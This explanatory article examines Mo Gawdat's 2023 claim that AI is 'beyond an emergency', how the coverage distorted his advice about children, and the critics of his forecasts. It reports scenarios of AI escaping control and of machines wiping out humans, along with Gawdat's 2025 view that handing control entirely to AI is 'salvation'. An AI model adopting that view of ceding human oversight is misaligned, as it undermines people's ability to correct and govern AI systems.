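# Mo Gawdat's 2023 warning that AI is "beyond an emergency" and his advice to wait before having children

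## What Gawdat said in June 2023 and how it was reported

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian author and former Google executive. In a podcast interview on 1 June 2023, The Diary of a CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* (2023), he called artificial intelligence "beyond an emergency" and "bigger than climate change". He also suggested that people without children "wait a couple of years" before having any. The warning and the advice both made headlines within days. Not all of the coverage was faithful to the interview, and Euronews quoted Gawdat as saying a sentence that does not appear in the published transcript.

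Gawdat trained as a civil engineer, took an MBA and started out as a systems engineer at IBM in Egypt. According to The Diary of a CEO's episode notes, he then moved to the technology firm NCR in Abu Dhabi, spent seven and a half years at Microsoft, and joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets. In 2013 he went to Google X, the company's division for experimental technology, and eventually became its chief business officer. He left in 2018 to start a campaign with the stated aim of making one billion people happier. He had written three books by 2023. *Solve for Happy* (2017) and *That Little Voice in Your Head* (2022) are part of that campaign, while *Scary Smart* (2021) is about AI and is the source of most of what he argued in 2023.

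The press sometimes overstated his position. Jamaica Gleaner's *Artificial intelligence is likely to think of the human race as "scum"* (2023) called him the "former boss" of Google X, and Euronews called him an AI expert. His job at Google X was commercial, and he described it to Bartlett as connecting innovative technology with the real world. He also said that he wrote code well into his fifties. But he had left Google about five years before June 2023, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

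His interviewer, Steven Bartlett, is a British entrepreneur who invests on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den*. He has hosted *The Diary of a CEO* since 2017, and it was the most downloaded podcast in the United Kingdom in 2022. The "Finally" in the title is an exaggeration, because this was Gawdat's third appearance and he had made an earlier one while promoting *Scary Smart*. Bartlett admitted on air that he had told his researcher at the time to skip the AI material and prepare questions about happiness, because "nobody really cares about artificial intelligence".

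By the spring of 2023, many people cared about the risks of AI. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked for a six-month pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak about its dangers, and *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported his comparison with climate change on 8 May. Gawdat was in the news on 25 May for telling another podcast that AI would probably think of humans as "scum". Both he and the climate comparison had therefore been in the news before Bartlett's episode came out.

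### The word "emergency"

Bartlett's team put "EMERGENCY EPISODE" in front of the title of the Diary of a CEO episode. The transcript opens with what Bartlett calls a disclaimer, followed by a request to subscribe. In the disclaimer, he said that this was probably the most important episode he had ever recorded and that it might leave listeners upset or sad. He was publishing it anyway, he said, because avoiding a bad future had to start with an uncomfortable conversation.

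Gawdat made the comparison with climate change unprompted, in his first answer. Bartlett had asked why the subject should matter to someone who had just clicked on the episode. Gawdat said it was "bigger than climate change, way bigger than COVID", and that the change would arrive in 2025 or 2026, not 2040.

"Emergency" was Bartlett's word. When he asked straight afterwards whether this was an emergency, Gawdat replied, "I don't like the word. It is an urgency." Gawdat accepted that there was a point of no return and that people were getting closer to it, but he objected to panic, which he thought would "repeat COVID all over again".

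After Gawdat proposed a 98% tax on AI-powered businesses, Bartlett tried again, saying, "This sounds like an emergency." Gawdat neither accepted nor rejected the word. He compared humanity's position with AI to the moment in Tetris when a player misplaces one block and knows the game is lost, though there are still minutes left to play. He said it made him emotional to say this.

The third time, Bartlett explained why he kept using the word. He had been reading about companies that notice a new technology too late, and one of the first pieces of advice he found was to "stage a crisis". He told Gawdat that, "whether you like the terminology or not", people will not act until they feel that something is an emergency. Gawdat answered that people should "walk the streets", and agreed when Bartlett asked if he meant protest.

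Later, the two discussed why people put off dealing with climate change. Bartlett said that in an anonymous poll he had run, most people said they would take a thousand dollars even if it put a year's worth of private-jet emissions into the air. He suggested that framing a problem as an emergency might make it a higher priority, and said again that AI sounded like one. This time Gawdat agreed, saying "Yes, sir." He said that Bartlett had chosen the words and that he himself did not want to call it a panic, then added, "It is beyond an emergency."

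Gawdat's explanation was narrower than the phrase that went into the headlines. He repeated that AI was bigger than climate change because, he said, something hugely disruptive to the whole planet was more likely to come from AI than from the climate within the next two years. That comparison leaves open which of the two will do more harm in the end.

The phrase "beyond an emergency" was Gawdat's own. It went further than anything Bartlett had asked him to agree to, and the climate comparison had been there from the first minute. But Gawdat had at first rejected the word "emergency", for a reason he never withdrew, and he said the famous sentence only on Bartlett's fourth attempt, just after Bartlett had explained why he wanted it. When Bartlett went on to imagine a listener sitting in a bedroom "with existential panic", Gawdat protested that he had not meant to cause any. Near the end he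 complained, "man, you get me to say things I don't want to say", and almost immediately spoke of "a sense of emergency" himself.

### The exchange about children

Gawdat made the remark about children while discussing how to live under a threat. For his own podcast, he had recently interviewed Stephen Jenkinson, a Canadian author who spent thirty years working with dying people. Jenkinson had told him that hope is "the wrong premise" because people who are told that a dying world is not dying lose the chance to live while they can. Gawdat concluded that a person can accept a threat and get on with life. He said it was no more certain that AI would threaten him than that a car would hit him on his way out of the building.

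Gawdat then advised people without children to "maybe wait a couple of years", so that there would be "a bit of certainty". He told people who already had children to "go kiss them, go live". He added that none of the things he and Bartlett had been discussing had happened yet, and that he might as well enjoy his coffee.

Bartlett said this seemed at odds with the talk of urgency. Gawdat asked why it had to be one or the other. Bartlett then restated the earlier remark as "maybe don't have kids right now", leaving out the two years. Gawdat said he would "definitely consider thinking about that". When Bartlett asked whether he would seriously consider not having kids, Gawdat again gave a time limit, saying "Wait a couple of years."

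Bartlett asked whether artificial intelligence was the reason to wait. "It's bigger than artificial intelligence, Steven," Gawdat replied. He listed AI alongside economic and geopolitical trouble and climate change, and called the combination a perfect storm. He asked whether people who really loved their children would want to expose them to all of this, and finished by asking why not wait "a couple of years."

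Most of what Gawdat said was gentler than the coverage suggested. His advice to wait had an end date and opened with "maybe", and AI was only part of the reason. But the question about loving one's children was a moral challenge, and a reader could reasonably find it alarming. Towards the end of the interview he returned to the subject in a milder tone, telling listeners to kiss their kids but to "make an informed decision" if they were thinking of having more.

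### The headlines

Two business outlets covered the episode on the day it came out, and neither mentioned children. Business Insider's *A former Google exec warned about the dangers of AI* paired "beyond an emergency" with "bigger than climate change" in its headline. The body of the article quoted the two-year comparison correctly but left out that Gawdat had first declined the word "emergency", so a reader would have taken it as his own starting point.

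Fortune's *The former chief business officer at Google's moonshot division* reported in its headline that Gawdat considered the need to regulate AI "beyond an emergency". In the interview, he used those words about the situation as a whole. The headline narrows his meaning but has a basis in what he said, because he had already called on governments to tax AI businesses and soon afterwards said that they needed to act at once. When Fortune spoke to him separately, he sounded much less apocalyptic. He said people should learn to use AI, and use it "in ways that you wouldn't mind being used against you".

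Gawdat's advice to wait before having children appeared in altered form within the week. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm or possible harm from AI. Its 6 June entry, *AI Expert Mo Gawdat Warns Against Having Children Due to AI Risks*, has an AI-written summary, labelled as such. According to that summary, the potential existential risks of AI (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) are so severe that prospective parents should wait "until AI is better controlled".

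Gawdat advised waiting a couple of years for a bit of certainty, not until AI was under control, which could take decades or never happen. He also didn't base the advice on extinction. Earlier in the interview he had put the probability of AI wiping people out of its own accord at "zero percent, at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years". In the near term, he worried about what people would do with AI. The summary also omits the economy, geopolitics and the climate. The page carries a notice that its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD, so it is not evidence that the OECD endorsed the warning.

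The best-known version of the story about Gawdat's advice on having children appeared on Euronews on 20 June. Palmer's *Hold off from having kids* quoted Gawdat as telling Bartlett that "the risks are so bad, in fact" that, considering all the other threats to humanity, people should "hold off from having kids if you are yet to become a parent". The headline also used the second half of that sentence, in quotation marks.

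The full transcript of the interview contains no such sentence. It also lacks the comparison with the film *Blade Runner* that Palmer attributed to Gawdat. The science fiction he mentioned was Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and RoboCop, which he said were "not what I fear at all". The transcript is rough and garbles some names, so it may have single words wrong. It is less likely to omit a whole sentence, especially as the exchange reads continuously without it. No earlier source for the sentence has been found, and until one is, it should not be treated as a quotation from Gawdat.

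The rest of Palmer's article is closer to the interview than its headline is. It reproduces the "perfect storm" passage, including the economy, geopolitics and the climate, with only small changes, so an attentive reader could see that AI was one worry among several. But the quotation stops just before "A couple of years. Why not?", and the time limit appears nowhere else in the article. That omission matters more than the doubtful sentence, because for a woman in her late thirties the difference between waiting until 2025 and waiting indefinitely could decide whether she has children at all.

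### The Flight Story appointment

The last few quotations in the Euronews article, and its subheading about the "biggest challenge humanity has ever faced", come from a company announcement that Gawdat had become chief AI officer of Flight Story, a marketing and communications firm Bartlett co-founded. Tech.eu's *Ex Google X, Mo Gawdat joins Flight Story* (2023) reported the appointment on 31 May, the day before the episode came out.

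Prolific North's *Steven Bartlett appoints ex-Google X lead as 'industry first' AI chief* carried longer statements from both men. Bartlett called AI the greatest existential risk to life as we know it and the most significant opportunity to improve it. Gawdat said that he could not change the course of AI but could "influence the way people perceive it", and that he was focusing on that. In July the firm launched an "AI Audit", a service to help client companies become "AI-enabled". Bdaily's *Steven Bartlett's digital marketing agency launches "industry-first" AI audit offering* (2023) described the audit as Gawdat's first task in the job.

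Neither the transcript nor the episode's notes mention that Bartlett's company had just hired Gawdat. Listeners could fairly complain that this was not disclosed, but it is a weaker argument against the warning itself. Gawdat had published the same alarm in *Scary Smart* two years earlier, and helping companies use AI ethically is consistent with his view that nobody will stop it. The connection is more relevant to how the warning was presented, since Bartlett ran a business that advised brands on AI and believed that people act only when they feel a crisis.

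The show already had a large audience before any newspaper took up the story, having passed ten million downloads in a single month in 2022. The headline about children then spread further without the interview. On 18 July, a podcast about living as a couple with two incomes and no children released *AI Expert Warns* (2023), an episode whose title continues "Hold Off From Having Kids". The episode description gives the rise of artificial intelligence as Gawdat's only reason.

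Gawdat returned to Bartlett's show on 1 June 2026, three years to the day after the emergency episode. The new episode, The Diary of a CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), was subtitled "You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!"

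## Gawdat's case that AI is an emergency

Gawdat traces his alarm about AI to a room full of robot arms at Google X. He told The Diary of a CEO that the robots in a car factory are precise but inflexible, and will miss a metal sheet that has shifted by a thousandth of a millimetre. Google X wanted arms that could handle unfamiliar objects, so its engineers put baskets of children's toys in front of a "farm" of grippers and left them to practise. Each arm reached down, failed to pick anything up, and held its empty gripper up to a camera so that the system could record the failed movement.

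The farm was one floor below Gawdat's office, and he used to walk past it thinking it would never succeed. One Friday after lunch, he saw an arm pick up a soft yellow ball and show it to the camera. He joked upstairs that the company had spent millions of dollars on a yellow ball. By Monday morning, he said, every arm was picking up every yellow ball. In an earlier version, which he told the journalist Hugo Rifkind in an interview when *Scary Smart* came out, the other arms could do it the next day, and two days later they could pick up anything.

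The speed struck him first. The arms had done in weeks what he said takes a child two years, and as soon as one of them had the skill, they all had it. It also struck him that nobody had told them how to do it. As a young programmer he had solved each problem himself and then given the computer the solution, whereas AI developers let the machine find its own. In the simplified example he gave Bartlett, one program makes random attempts at recognising a cup, a second marks the attempts, and a third makes small changes to the best one before the cycle repeats. He compared this to a toddler pushing a wooden cylinder at a board until it goes through the round hole. Much of his worry about control arises because people who build machines this way do not know exactly what the machines have learned.

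He also came away believing that there was "a sentience to them". His definition of sentience was broad enough (free will, awareness of one's surroundings, a beginning and an end) for him to say that AI already met it. He told Rifkind that even a pebble is conscious of gravity, which Rifkind thought was "sort of bollocks". A group of machines sharing one lucky grasp is good evidence of fast learning but very weak evidence of an inner life. Gawdat's case for an emergency does not depend on AI being sentient, though, because a machine can put people out of work or help an army without feelings. The comparison with children matters more, since his main remedy depends on it.

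### The inevitables

*Scary Smart* is built on three predictions that Gawdat calls inevitables, with a hopeful fourth at the end of the book.

He begins by claiming that nobody will stop AI because the competitors don't trust each other. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose Google is deciding whether to pause its work on AI. If its rivals carry on, pausing would ruin it. If they pause too, carrying on would put it ahead. Google therefore carries on in either case, and its rivals reason the same way, so they all end up in a race they might prefer to avoid.

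Gawdat told Bartlett that this was why Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could not do what the open letter asked. Even if someone forced Meta to stop, Gawdat said, it might secretly continue in its laboratory, and there would still be a 14-year-old writing code in a garage. He thought China and the United States were in the same position. He compared all of them to Robert Oppenheimer, who he said kept building the atomic bomb because "If I don't, someone else will."

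This is the strongest part of his case because it explains how people who openly fear the technology can keep building it, without requiring anyone in AI to be wicked.

Gawdat then argues that machines will become far smarter than people. He told Bartlett that his book predicts "a billion times smarter than us by 2045", though the page for *Scary Smart* on his website gives 2049. To show that machines were already close to human genius, he put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and Einstein's at 160. He said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor, and that another tenfold increase would mean an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months. The arithmetic doesn't work, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people and cannot be multiplied by ten.

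However, his argument depends only on the gap being large, not on its exact size. He compares future AI to Einstein and people to flies, and asks what would stop Einstein from swatting them, according to a review by the IET, a professional body for engineers. Gawdat uses the physics term "singularity" for the moment when this gap opens. He explained that the known laws of physics hold up to the edge of a black hole, but nobody can be sure that they hold beyond it. In the same way, people can't predict what machines much cleverer than themselves will do.

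Gawdat gave Bartlett two very different accounts of ChatGPT's abilities. He agreed "100%" when Bartlett suggested that AI was smarter than 99.99% of the population, and said that ChatGPT knew a thousand times more than any human. Moments later he called it "actually not a very intelligent machine", because it was simply predicting the next word, and compared it to a child whose parents had made them memorise the American presidents. But he expected AI to produce original ideas very soon, because he thinks of creativity as a procedure of listing every possible solution to a problem and removing those that people have already tried.

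The third inevitable is that bad things will happen. Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a digest of *Scary Smart*, describes the near-term harms in the book as less dramatic than a robot uprising but potentially more insidious, and begins with people who deliberately use AI to hurt others. Gawdat put job losses first when he spoke to Bartlett. "A person using AI will take your job", he said, because someone who has mastered the tools will do the work of ten who have not. Whole categories of job would then disappear, whether in one year or in seven. He expected a small market for human work to survive, as it has for handmade cars, and imagined that someone might buy his next book because a human wrote it and be charmed by a typo.

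He saw a failure of responsibility behind the job losses. He said the consequences of AI fall on people who have no say in it, rather than on those who write the code. He had told Rifkind that the four main uses of AI were "selling, gambling, spying and killing". In 2023 he talked about criminals and governments using it to break into databases, and about an arms race in which every developer aims to beat a competitor.

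Gawdat's fourth inevitable, the hopeful one, is that greater intelligence will favour abundance over destruction. He explained it with the example of a village threatened by a tiger. People would kill the tiger, he said, but life would produce lots of gazelles on the other side of the village, so the tiger would have no need to come. He thinks that people who care about other species tend to be a little more intelligent than people who don't. If that trend continues, a machine far cleverer than anyone would have no reason to get rid of rhinos or humans, though it might restrict how humans live.

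Bartlett objected that a machine that found humans annoying and saw them heating the planet could logically decide to remove them. Gawdat's reply, that human behaviour would be the cause, does not make that outcome any less likely. Gawdat had also just admitted that some intelligent people "still don't give a damn", which he attributed to their values. If values can differ that much among intelligent people, intelligence alone won't guarantee that a machine has good ones.

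### Why regulation could not wait

Gawdat considers these predictions an emergency because he thinks governments can regulate AI only while it is a product that businesses make and control. Once it is smarter than the people regulating it, he said, "you can't regulate an angry teenager". This was the point of no return he had in mind when he spoke of urgency at the start of the interview.

He thought that point was approaching fast because machines were beginning to improve machines. He said ChatGPT could already make human code two and a half times better in a quarter of cases. A person might prompt it 200 times a day, while a software agent could do so two million times an hour. He also said developers were finding abilities they had not planned, such as Google's chatbot Bard speaking Persian, though he allowed that its training data might have included a little Persian.

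Gawdat compared the situation to a misplaced block in Tetris, referring to three specific mistakes. He said AI developers had always told each other not to put AI on the open internet, not to teach it to code and not to let agents work with it until they knew it had people's interests in mind, but had then done all three. He dismissed the reply that someone could simply pull the plug, and criticized computer scientists who had assumed they would solve the problem of control later.

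### Killer robots

Gawdat gave a probability of zero to robots hunting people through the streets, because he thought other disasters would come first. If people built killer robots, other people would order them to kill long before the robots decided to do so on their own. Or a country might start a war just because it heard that its enemy had put a machine in charge of nuclear weapons.

He could think of only two ways in which AI might destroy humanity on its own. In "unintentional destruction", a machine detects that oxygen is rusting its circuits and reduces the amount in the air without regard for people, much as a farmer sprays a field without regard for insects. In "pest control", it clears the inhabitants out of New York City to make room for data centres. He gave these scenarios zero probability too, for at least 50 years.

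Gawdat was ranking dangers when he gave the zeros, and he put the machines' own intentions low because he considered human intentions much more dangerous. The zeros are therefore less comforting than they sound. He was also inconsistent, since he had said earlier in the interview that Skynet and RoboCop "could happen."

### Remedies

Gawdat's main request to governments was a 98% tax on businesses that use AI. It would slow the technology down, which was also the aim of the open letter, and would raise money for people who lost their jobs or for work on keeping AI safe. He predicted that within a year governments would need that money to support workers as they had during COVID. The rate was a rough figure, and later in the conversation he suggested "70, 80", compared with 17% for a company that makes soap.

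Bartlett said that if Britain did this, Silicon Valley would get the benefits instead, and that he would go to Dubai and build AI there. "Yeah, you're right," Gawdat said. "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" He argued that countries that refused to tax AI would eventually run short of money themselves, because the gains would go to businesses and not to the people. But he accepted that Bartlett had described the same prisoner's dilemma as before, and added that a company could avoid the tax by calling its AI something else.

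Gawdat told investors to fund ethical AI, and developers to write ethical code or leave. Bartlett warned him about "wishful thinking", since investors would have to believe that ethical AI paid better. Gawdat insisted that it did, citing the "toothbrush test" used at Google: anyone who solves a real problem for a billion people, so well that they want the solution twice a day, is bound to make a lot of money. This is a better argument for useful products than for ethical ones, because a billion people may well want something twice a day that is bad for them. Gawdat himself complained in the same interview that people were slaves to Instagram. He also wanted people to protest to pressure governments to act.

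The remedy he cared about most was for people to become "good parents" to AI. He thought that people can't influence a machine's intelligence, but that it picks up its values from the people it observes and talks to. He compared AI to Superman, who became a hero because the Kents raised him to protect others and could have become a villain if they had told him to rob banks. He argued that if enough people behave well towards AI and towards each other online, machines will learn to refuse bad orders. A machine asked to kill a million people, he said, would instead talk to the enemy's machine and settle the matter in a microsecond. He said 1% of humanity would be enough and called this his calculation, but did not show how he reached it.

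Unlike the tax, this idea does not require anyone to wait for a rival to agree. But Gawdat had already ruled out a change of direction by the few thousand people who control AI, so Rifkind asked why it should be any easier to change everybody else. "It's not," Gawdat replied. "But it is the only way." By the end of the 2023 interview he was less sure of that. He told Bartlett that they had found a loophole in every idea, and that being a good parent might fix AI in the long term but would not stop people from abusing it in the meantime.

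### Changes of mind since 2023

Two years later, in The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), released in August, Gawdat said he used to think people could change course and avoid that period of abuse, but now believed a dystopia was unavoidable. He said it had already begun and would last 12 to 15 years, with more signs in 2026 and a clear slide in 2027. When Bartlett asked why, Gawdat talked about the money to be made from lending for wars and replacing weapons, which doesn't explain why the slide would come in 2027.

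He summarised the dystopia as "FACE RIPS", an acronym for the things he expects to change beyond recognition: freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power. In his account of power and freedom, AI concentrates power in a few companies and states, but cheap technology also spreads it. Houthi fighters in Yemen, he says, can attack a warship worth hundreds of millions of dollars with a $3,000 drone. People at the top then feel threatened from every direction and respond with surveillance and forced compliance.

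He had also become more pessimistic about work. Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the idea that AI will create new jobs to replace the old ones "100% crap", and reported his warning that chief executives were replaceable too. In the interview, he challenged Bartlett to name one new job that a machine could not do. Bartlett suggested his girlfriend's breathwork retreats. Gawdat agreed that demand for human connection would grow, but asked who would pay for the retreats once accountants had lost their salaries. He also did not trust a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, to solve the problem. He feared that the owners of the machines would come to see it as a cost and pay less and less.

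Gawdat's way out of the dystopia was to hand control to AI completely, which he called "our salvation". He expects the race between states to bring this about. If China puts an AI in charge of its weapons, the United States will have to do the same or lose, and leaders who want to stay in power will delegate one decision after another until machines make all of them. He expects the worst years to come before that, while people he called "stupid leaders" still control brilliant machines.

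Gawdat said the machines would be kind because of what he called the minimum energy principle. He argued that intelligence brings order to a universe that tends towards disorder, and that more intelligent beings waste less. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives and people, so in his view a superintelligent machine would not do it. Bartlett asked whether an AI that cared about efficiency would also object to sick people using the health service, or to his having children. Gawdat thought the first was definitely true, and on children he returned to his tiger example, this time with deer. His argument leaves a gap because it depends on what the machine counts as waste, which a preference for efficiency does not determine.

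Gawdat had already expressed this faith in machines near the end of the 2023 interview, when he said that in the long term, "because the machines are in charge, we're all going to be fine", and that they would make things better in the 2040s. Between the two interviews, he lost hope of avoiding the bad years before that. He now wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead of its design. He argued that nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but cannot kill, while any state can make it a crime to kill someone with one. He still hoped for international cooperation through a shared AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He had also started to build AI himself, with a company called Emma.Love that is meant to help people find lasting relationships and, in the process, teach machines what humans care about.

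By June 2026 his claims had grown again. According to The Diary of a CEO's description of that month's episode, he said that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, had already arrived and that 30% of jobs would disappear by 2027. In 2025 he had estimated that AI added 50 to 80 points to his IQ, and the 2026 description advertises a boost of 400 points for listeners.

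Pan Macmillan has announced the hardback of Gawdat's next book, *Alive*, for 15 October 2026, while the bookseller Booktopia lists the ebook for 2 March 2027. He wrote it with "Trixie", a character he created out of several AI platforms. In its summary, the publisher repeats his view that the problem is the values of the people who wield AI, raises the possibility of a "machine-driven utopia", and promises a thirteen-step framework for coping with the changes. Apple's bookshop lists the book under health and well-being. Its subtitle is "A Human's Guide to Living in the World of AI", whereas the subtitle of *Scary Smart* included the words "How You Can Save Our World".

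## Objections to the warning and the record of its forecasts

Hugo Rifkind was "half-convinced" after interviewing Gawdat in 2021. He now believed in the threat from AI but could not see billions of people behaving better because of it. He ended by saying he was glad that Gawdat was more likely than he was to be right.

Other critics disputed the part of Gawdat's argument that Rifkind accepted. Lifewire asked two of them about his claims on robot arms and the singularity. Sean O'Brien, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, called the singularity "a fantasy" and said AI was not close to matching human intelligence. Lian Jye Su, an AI industry analyst, thought the singularity might need only one or two more generations of hardware and software, but added that developers would also have to give the AI complete authority, with no checks or kill switch.

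O'Brien's objection is weaker now than it was at the time. Su noted then that most AI did a single task, but one language model now writes code, translates and does mathematics. Su's point about authority holds up better, because a very clever machine can do little until somebody connects it to other systems. Gawdat's best reply is the race he described to Bartlett, in which companies and armies hand over authority because they fear their rivals will do it first. That claim about institutions could prove wrong if governments set effective limits.

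Lifewire also reported that Gawdat thought the successful robot arm was showing off to the researchers. His own 2023 account suggests a more ordinary explanation, because the arm holding the yellow ball did the same thing every arm had always done when its hand was empty.

### An executive on a technical subject

Given Gawdat's commercial career, a listener could fairly ask whether he is the AI expert that Euronews called him. His interview with The Diary of a CEO has a few technical slips. His story about teaching AI, in which one program makes random attempts and another keeps the best, describes an evolutionary search. ChatGPT's developers instead have the model predict a word, measure how wrong it was, and calculate which way to adjust each of its billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. Gawdat did hedge by saying that his story showed how developers "used to" teach machines.

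In Gawdat's defence, he saw some of AI's progress early and up close. He told Rifkind that he attended an early, confidential briefing at which Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, described a program that played Atari games well after four hours of learning and was the best player on the planet after six. But Gawdat also told Rifkind that he was thrilled at the time and had "missed" the danger, like everyone else.

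As a former chief business officer, Gawdat is probably a better judge than most computer scientists of what a company does when its rivals won't stop, and his strongest argument is about this. His background gives him no such advantage on what goes on inside AI systems, where his claims are weakest.

### An IQ of 1,600

The IQ of 155 that Gawdat gave for ChatGPT probably came from Eka Roivainen, a Finnish psychologist who tested it with the verbal part of a standard adult intelligence test. Roivainen reported the score in *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test* (2023), which Scientific American published about two months before the interview. Yet ChatGPT could not work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. People with large vocabularies usually reason well, so a vocabulary test helps indicate how well a person reasons. But a program that has processed a large part of the internet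 can have a large vocabulary without reasoning well.

Gawdat's step from 155 to 1,600 fails for a different reason. Test makers try their questions on a large sample of people, rank the results, and fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. An IQ score therefore expresses how rare a performance is among people:

- A score of 155 is 3.7 standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 8,000 would reach.
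- A score of 160, Gawdat's figure for Einstein, is four standard deviations above, or about one person in 32,000.
- A score of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above. On the bell curve, the chance of a person reaching it is about one in 10^2174, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

Nobody could write a test that measured such an IQ. The scale also has no true zero, so multiplying an IQ by ten makes no more sense than calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

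Gawdat used the number to set a date, concluding that a "true singularity" might be a few months away. He could reasonably reply that the number was shorthand for a machine far beyond human understanding, and that such a machine doesn't need an IQ, but without the arithmetic he had no reason to say months rather than decades.

### Machines with feelings

Gawdat told Bartlett that AI was "definitely aware" and that he would "dare say they feel emotions". He defined fear as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one. He said a machine could make that judgement about a tidal wave approaching its data centre and copy its code somewhere else, much as a pufferfish puffs up. He then conceded that he did not mean "today's machines, but very, very soon". He also expected AI to have more emotions than people, reasoning that people have more than pufferfish and that AI will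 be cleverer than people.

Gawdat's definition of fear describes its function but not how it feels. A weather service's computer predicts that tomorrow will be less safe than today whenever it forecasts a storm, yet few people would call it frightened. When Rifkind objected that living things play and feel pleasure, Gawdat answered that AI was the world champion at *Jeopardy!* and Atari games, which demonstrates skill but not pleasure.

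Most specialists who spoke publicly in 2022 about whether AI was sentient disagreed with Gawdat. That June, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's chatbots had become sentient. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who belongs to an AI research group at Berkeley, said in Jordan News' *AI does not have thoughts, no matter what you think* that the abilities of large language models made them no more likely to be sentient than rocks. Gawdat might accept the comparison, but only because he uses the word "conscious" so broadly that it applies to a pebble.

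The specialists were not unanimous. The same article quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the technology of the day might be "slightly conscious". Gawdat's best reply was to ask, "Do you know what makes you alive?" Ackerman (2025), in *I've been researching generative AI for years*, gives him some support by arguing that people barely understand their own consciousness. But if people understand consciousness too poorly to rule it out in a machine, they also can't establish that AI is sentient "in every possible way".

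### Bigger than climate change?

Gawdat said that AI was more likely than climate change to disrupt the whole planet within two years. He also said that AI was simply "bigger". The headlines combined these two claims.

When the two years ended in June 2025, AI had changed the way many people wrote, studied and programmed, but it had not disrupted the entire planet as COVID had. The International Monetary Fund's April 2025 *World Economic Outlook* estimated that the world economy had grown by 3.3% in 2024, an ordinary rate, and expected a slowdown in 2025 largely because of tariffs. Climate change had not caused a sudden global disruption either, though the World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the warmest year on record, about 1.55°C above the late nineteenth-century average.

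This doesn't prove Gawdat wrong, because one event can be more likely than another without either happening. But a two-year comparison with climate change was bound to make AI look more dangerous. Warming builds up over decades, so almost any fast-moving technology could look more dangerous over such a short period.

Whether AI is a larger problem than climate change depends partly on how long the damage lasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in *Climate Change 2023*, estimated that more than three billion people live in places or conditions that make them highly vulnerable to climate change, and concluded that seas will keep rising for centuries at least. Gawdat expects the bad years of AI to end, with machines making things better in the 2040s. He also sees no chance that AI will choose to wipe people out for at least 50 years. It is hard to see from these forecasts why AI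 would be the larger problem.

Gawdat does seem to believe that AI is a more urgent problem than climate change. He told Bartlett that possible good outcomes included a natural disaster or an economic crisis that slowed AI down. In one version, which he attributed to Elon Musk, climate change destroys the infrastructure that AI runs on, and Gawdat called this preferable to "an existential threat". His best argument for putting AI first is that it could make every other problem better or worse. He said people were clever enough to build a plane that flies to Sydney, but not one that doesn't burn the planet on the way. By this argument, more intelligence could solve that problem if the people directing it wanted to.

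Geoffrey Hinton had made a similar but more cautious comparison a few weeks earlier. "I wouldn't like to devalue climate change," he told Reuters, according to Daniel, before adding that AI "might end up being more urgent". He reasoned that people already know the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, while with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". This is a reason to do more research on AI, and someone could accept it while still believing that climate change will do more harm.

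Hinton has the technical authority that Gawdat lacks, but his remark confirms only part of what Gawdat said. The two men agree that competition makes a pause unrealistic and that bad actors will misuse AI. Hinton was also worried that machines could become cleverer than people and take over, which Gawdat considered a distant problem. Hinton did not say that AI would disrupt the planet within two years.

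### Doom and present harms

Many critics of the AI warnings of 2023 were answering predictions of extinction or a machine takeover. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Three academics in UM-Dearborn's *Is AI really a threat to human civilization?* (2023) thought the extinction warnings were overblown but were concerned about other ways AI was changing the world. Gawdat could have agreed with most of this, since he told Bartlett that "the immediate risks are three, four years away" and that people should deal with those before worrying about a war with machines.

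Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, raised a related objection in November 2026. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he was also worried about "1,000 other things" that were already going to happen. He mentioned jobs and the damage AI was doing to schools. He wanted governments to encourage uses of AI that help people work rather than uses that replace them, and feared that nobody would discuss such choices if the only subject was whether AI will "kill us all".

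Gawdat shares Mollick's priorities more than his headlines suggest. He spent much of the 2023 interview on jobs, concentrated power and loneliness. But the episode had "emergency" in its title, and he opened it by calling AI "the most existential debate and challenge humanity will ever face". A listener who remembered only that would have learned little about what to do for schools or call centres. His talk of conscious machines has the same drawback. NYU Tandon's *No, the AI chatbots (still) aren't sentient* reports critics' complaint that the subject distracts from more immediate dangers.

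Mollick and Gawdat disagree much more about work. Mollick says that jobs tend to evolve, and that most chief executives he talks to don't want pure automation, because firing everyone wouldn't give them an advantage over competitors. Fortune reported Gawdat's view that only the best people in any job will remain, and only for a while. The executives may be sincere and still automate when a cheaper rival appears, as Gawdat's prisoner's dilemma would predict. Evidence of what firms do is therefore more useful than their leaders' statements about what they want.

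### How the forecasts turned out

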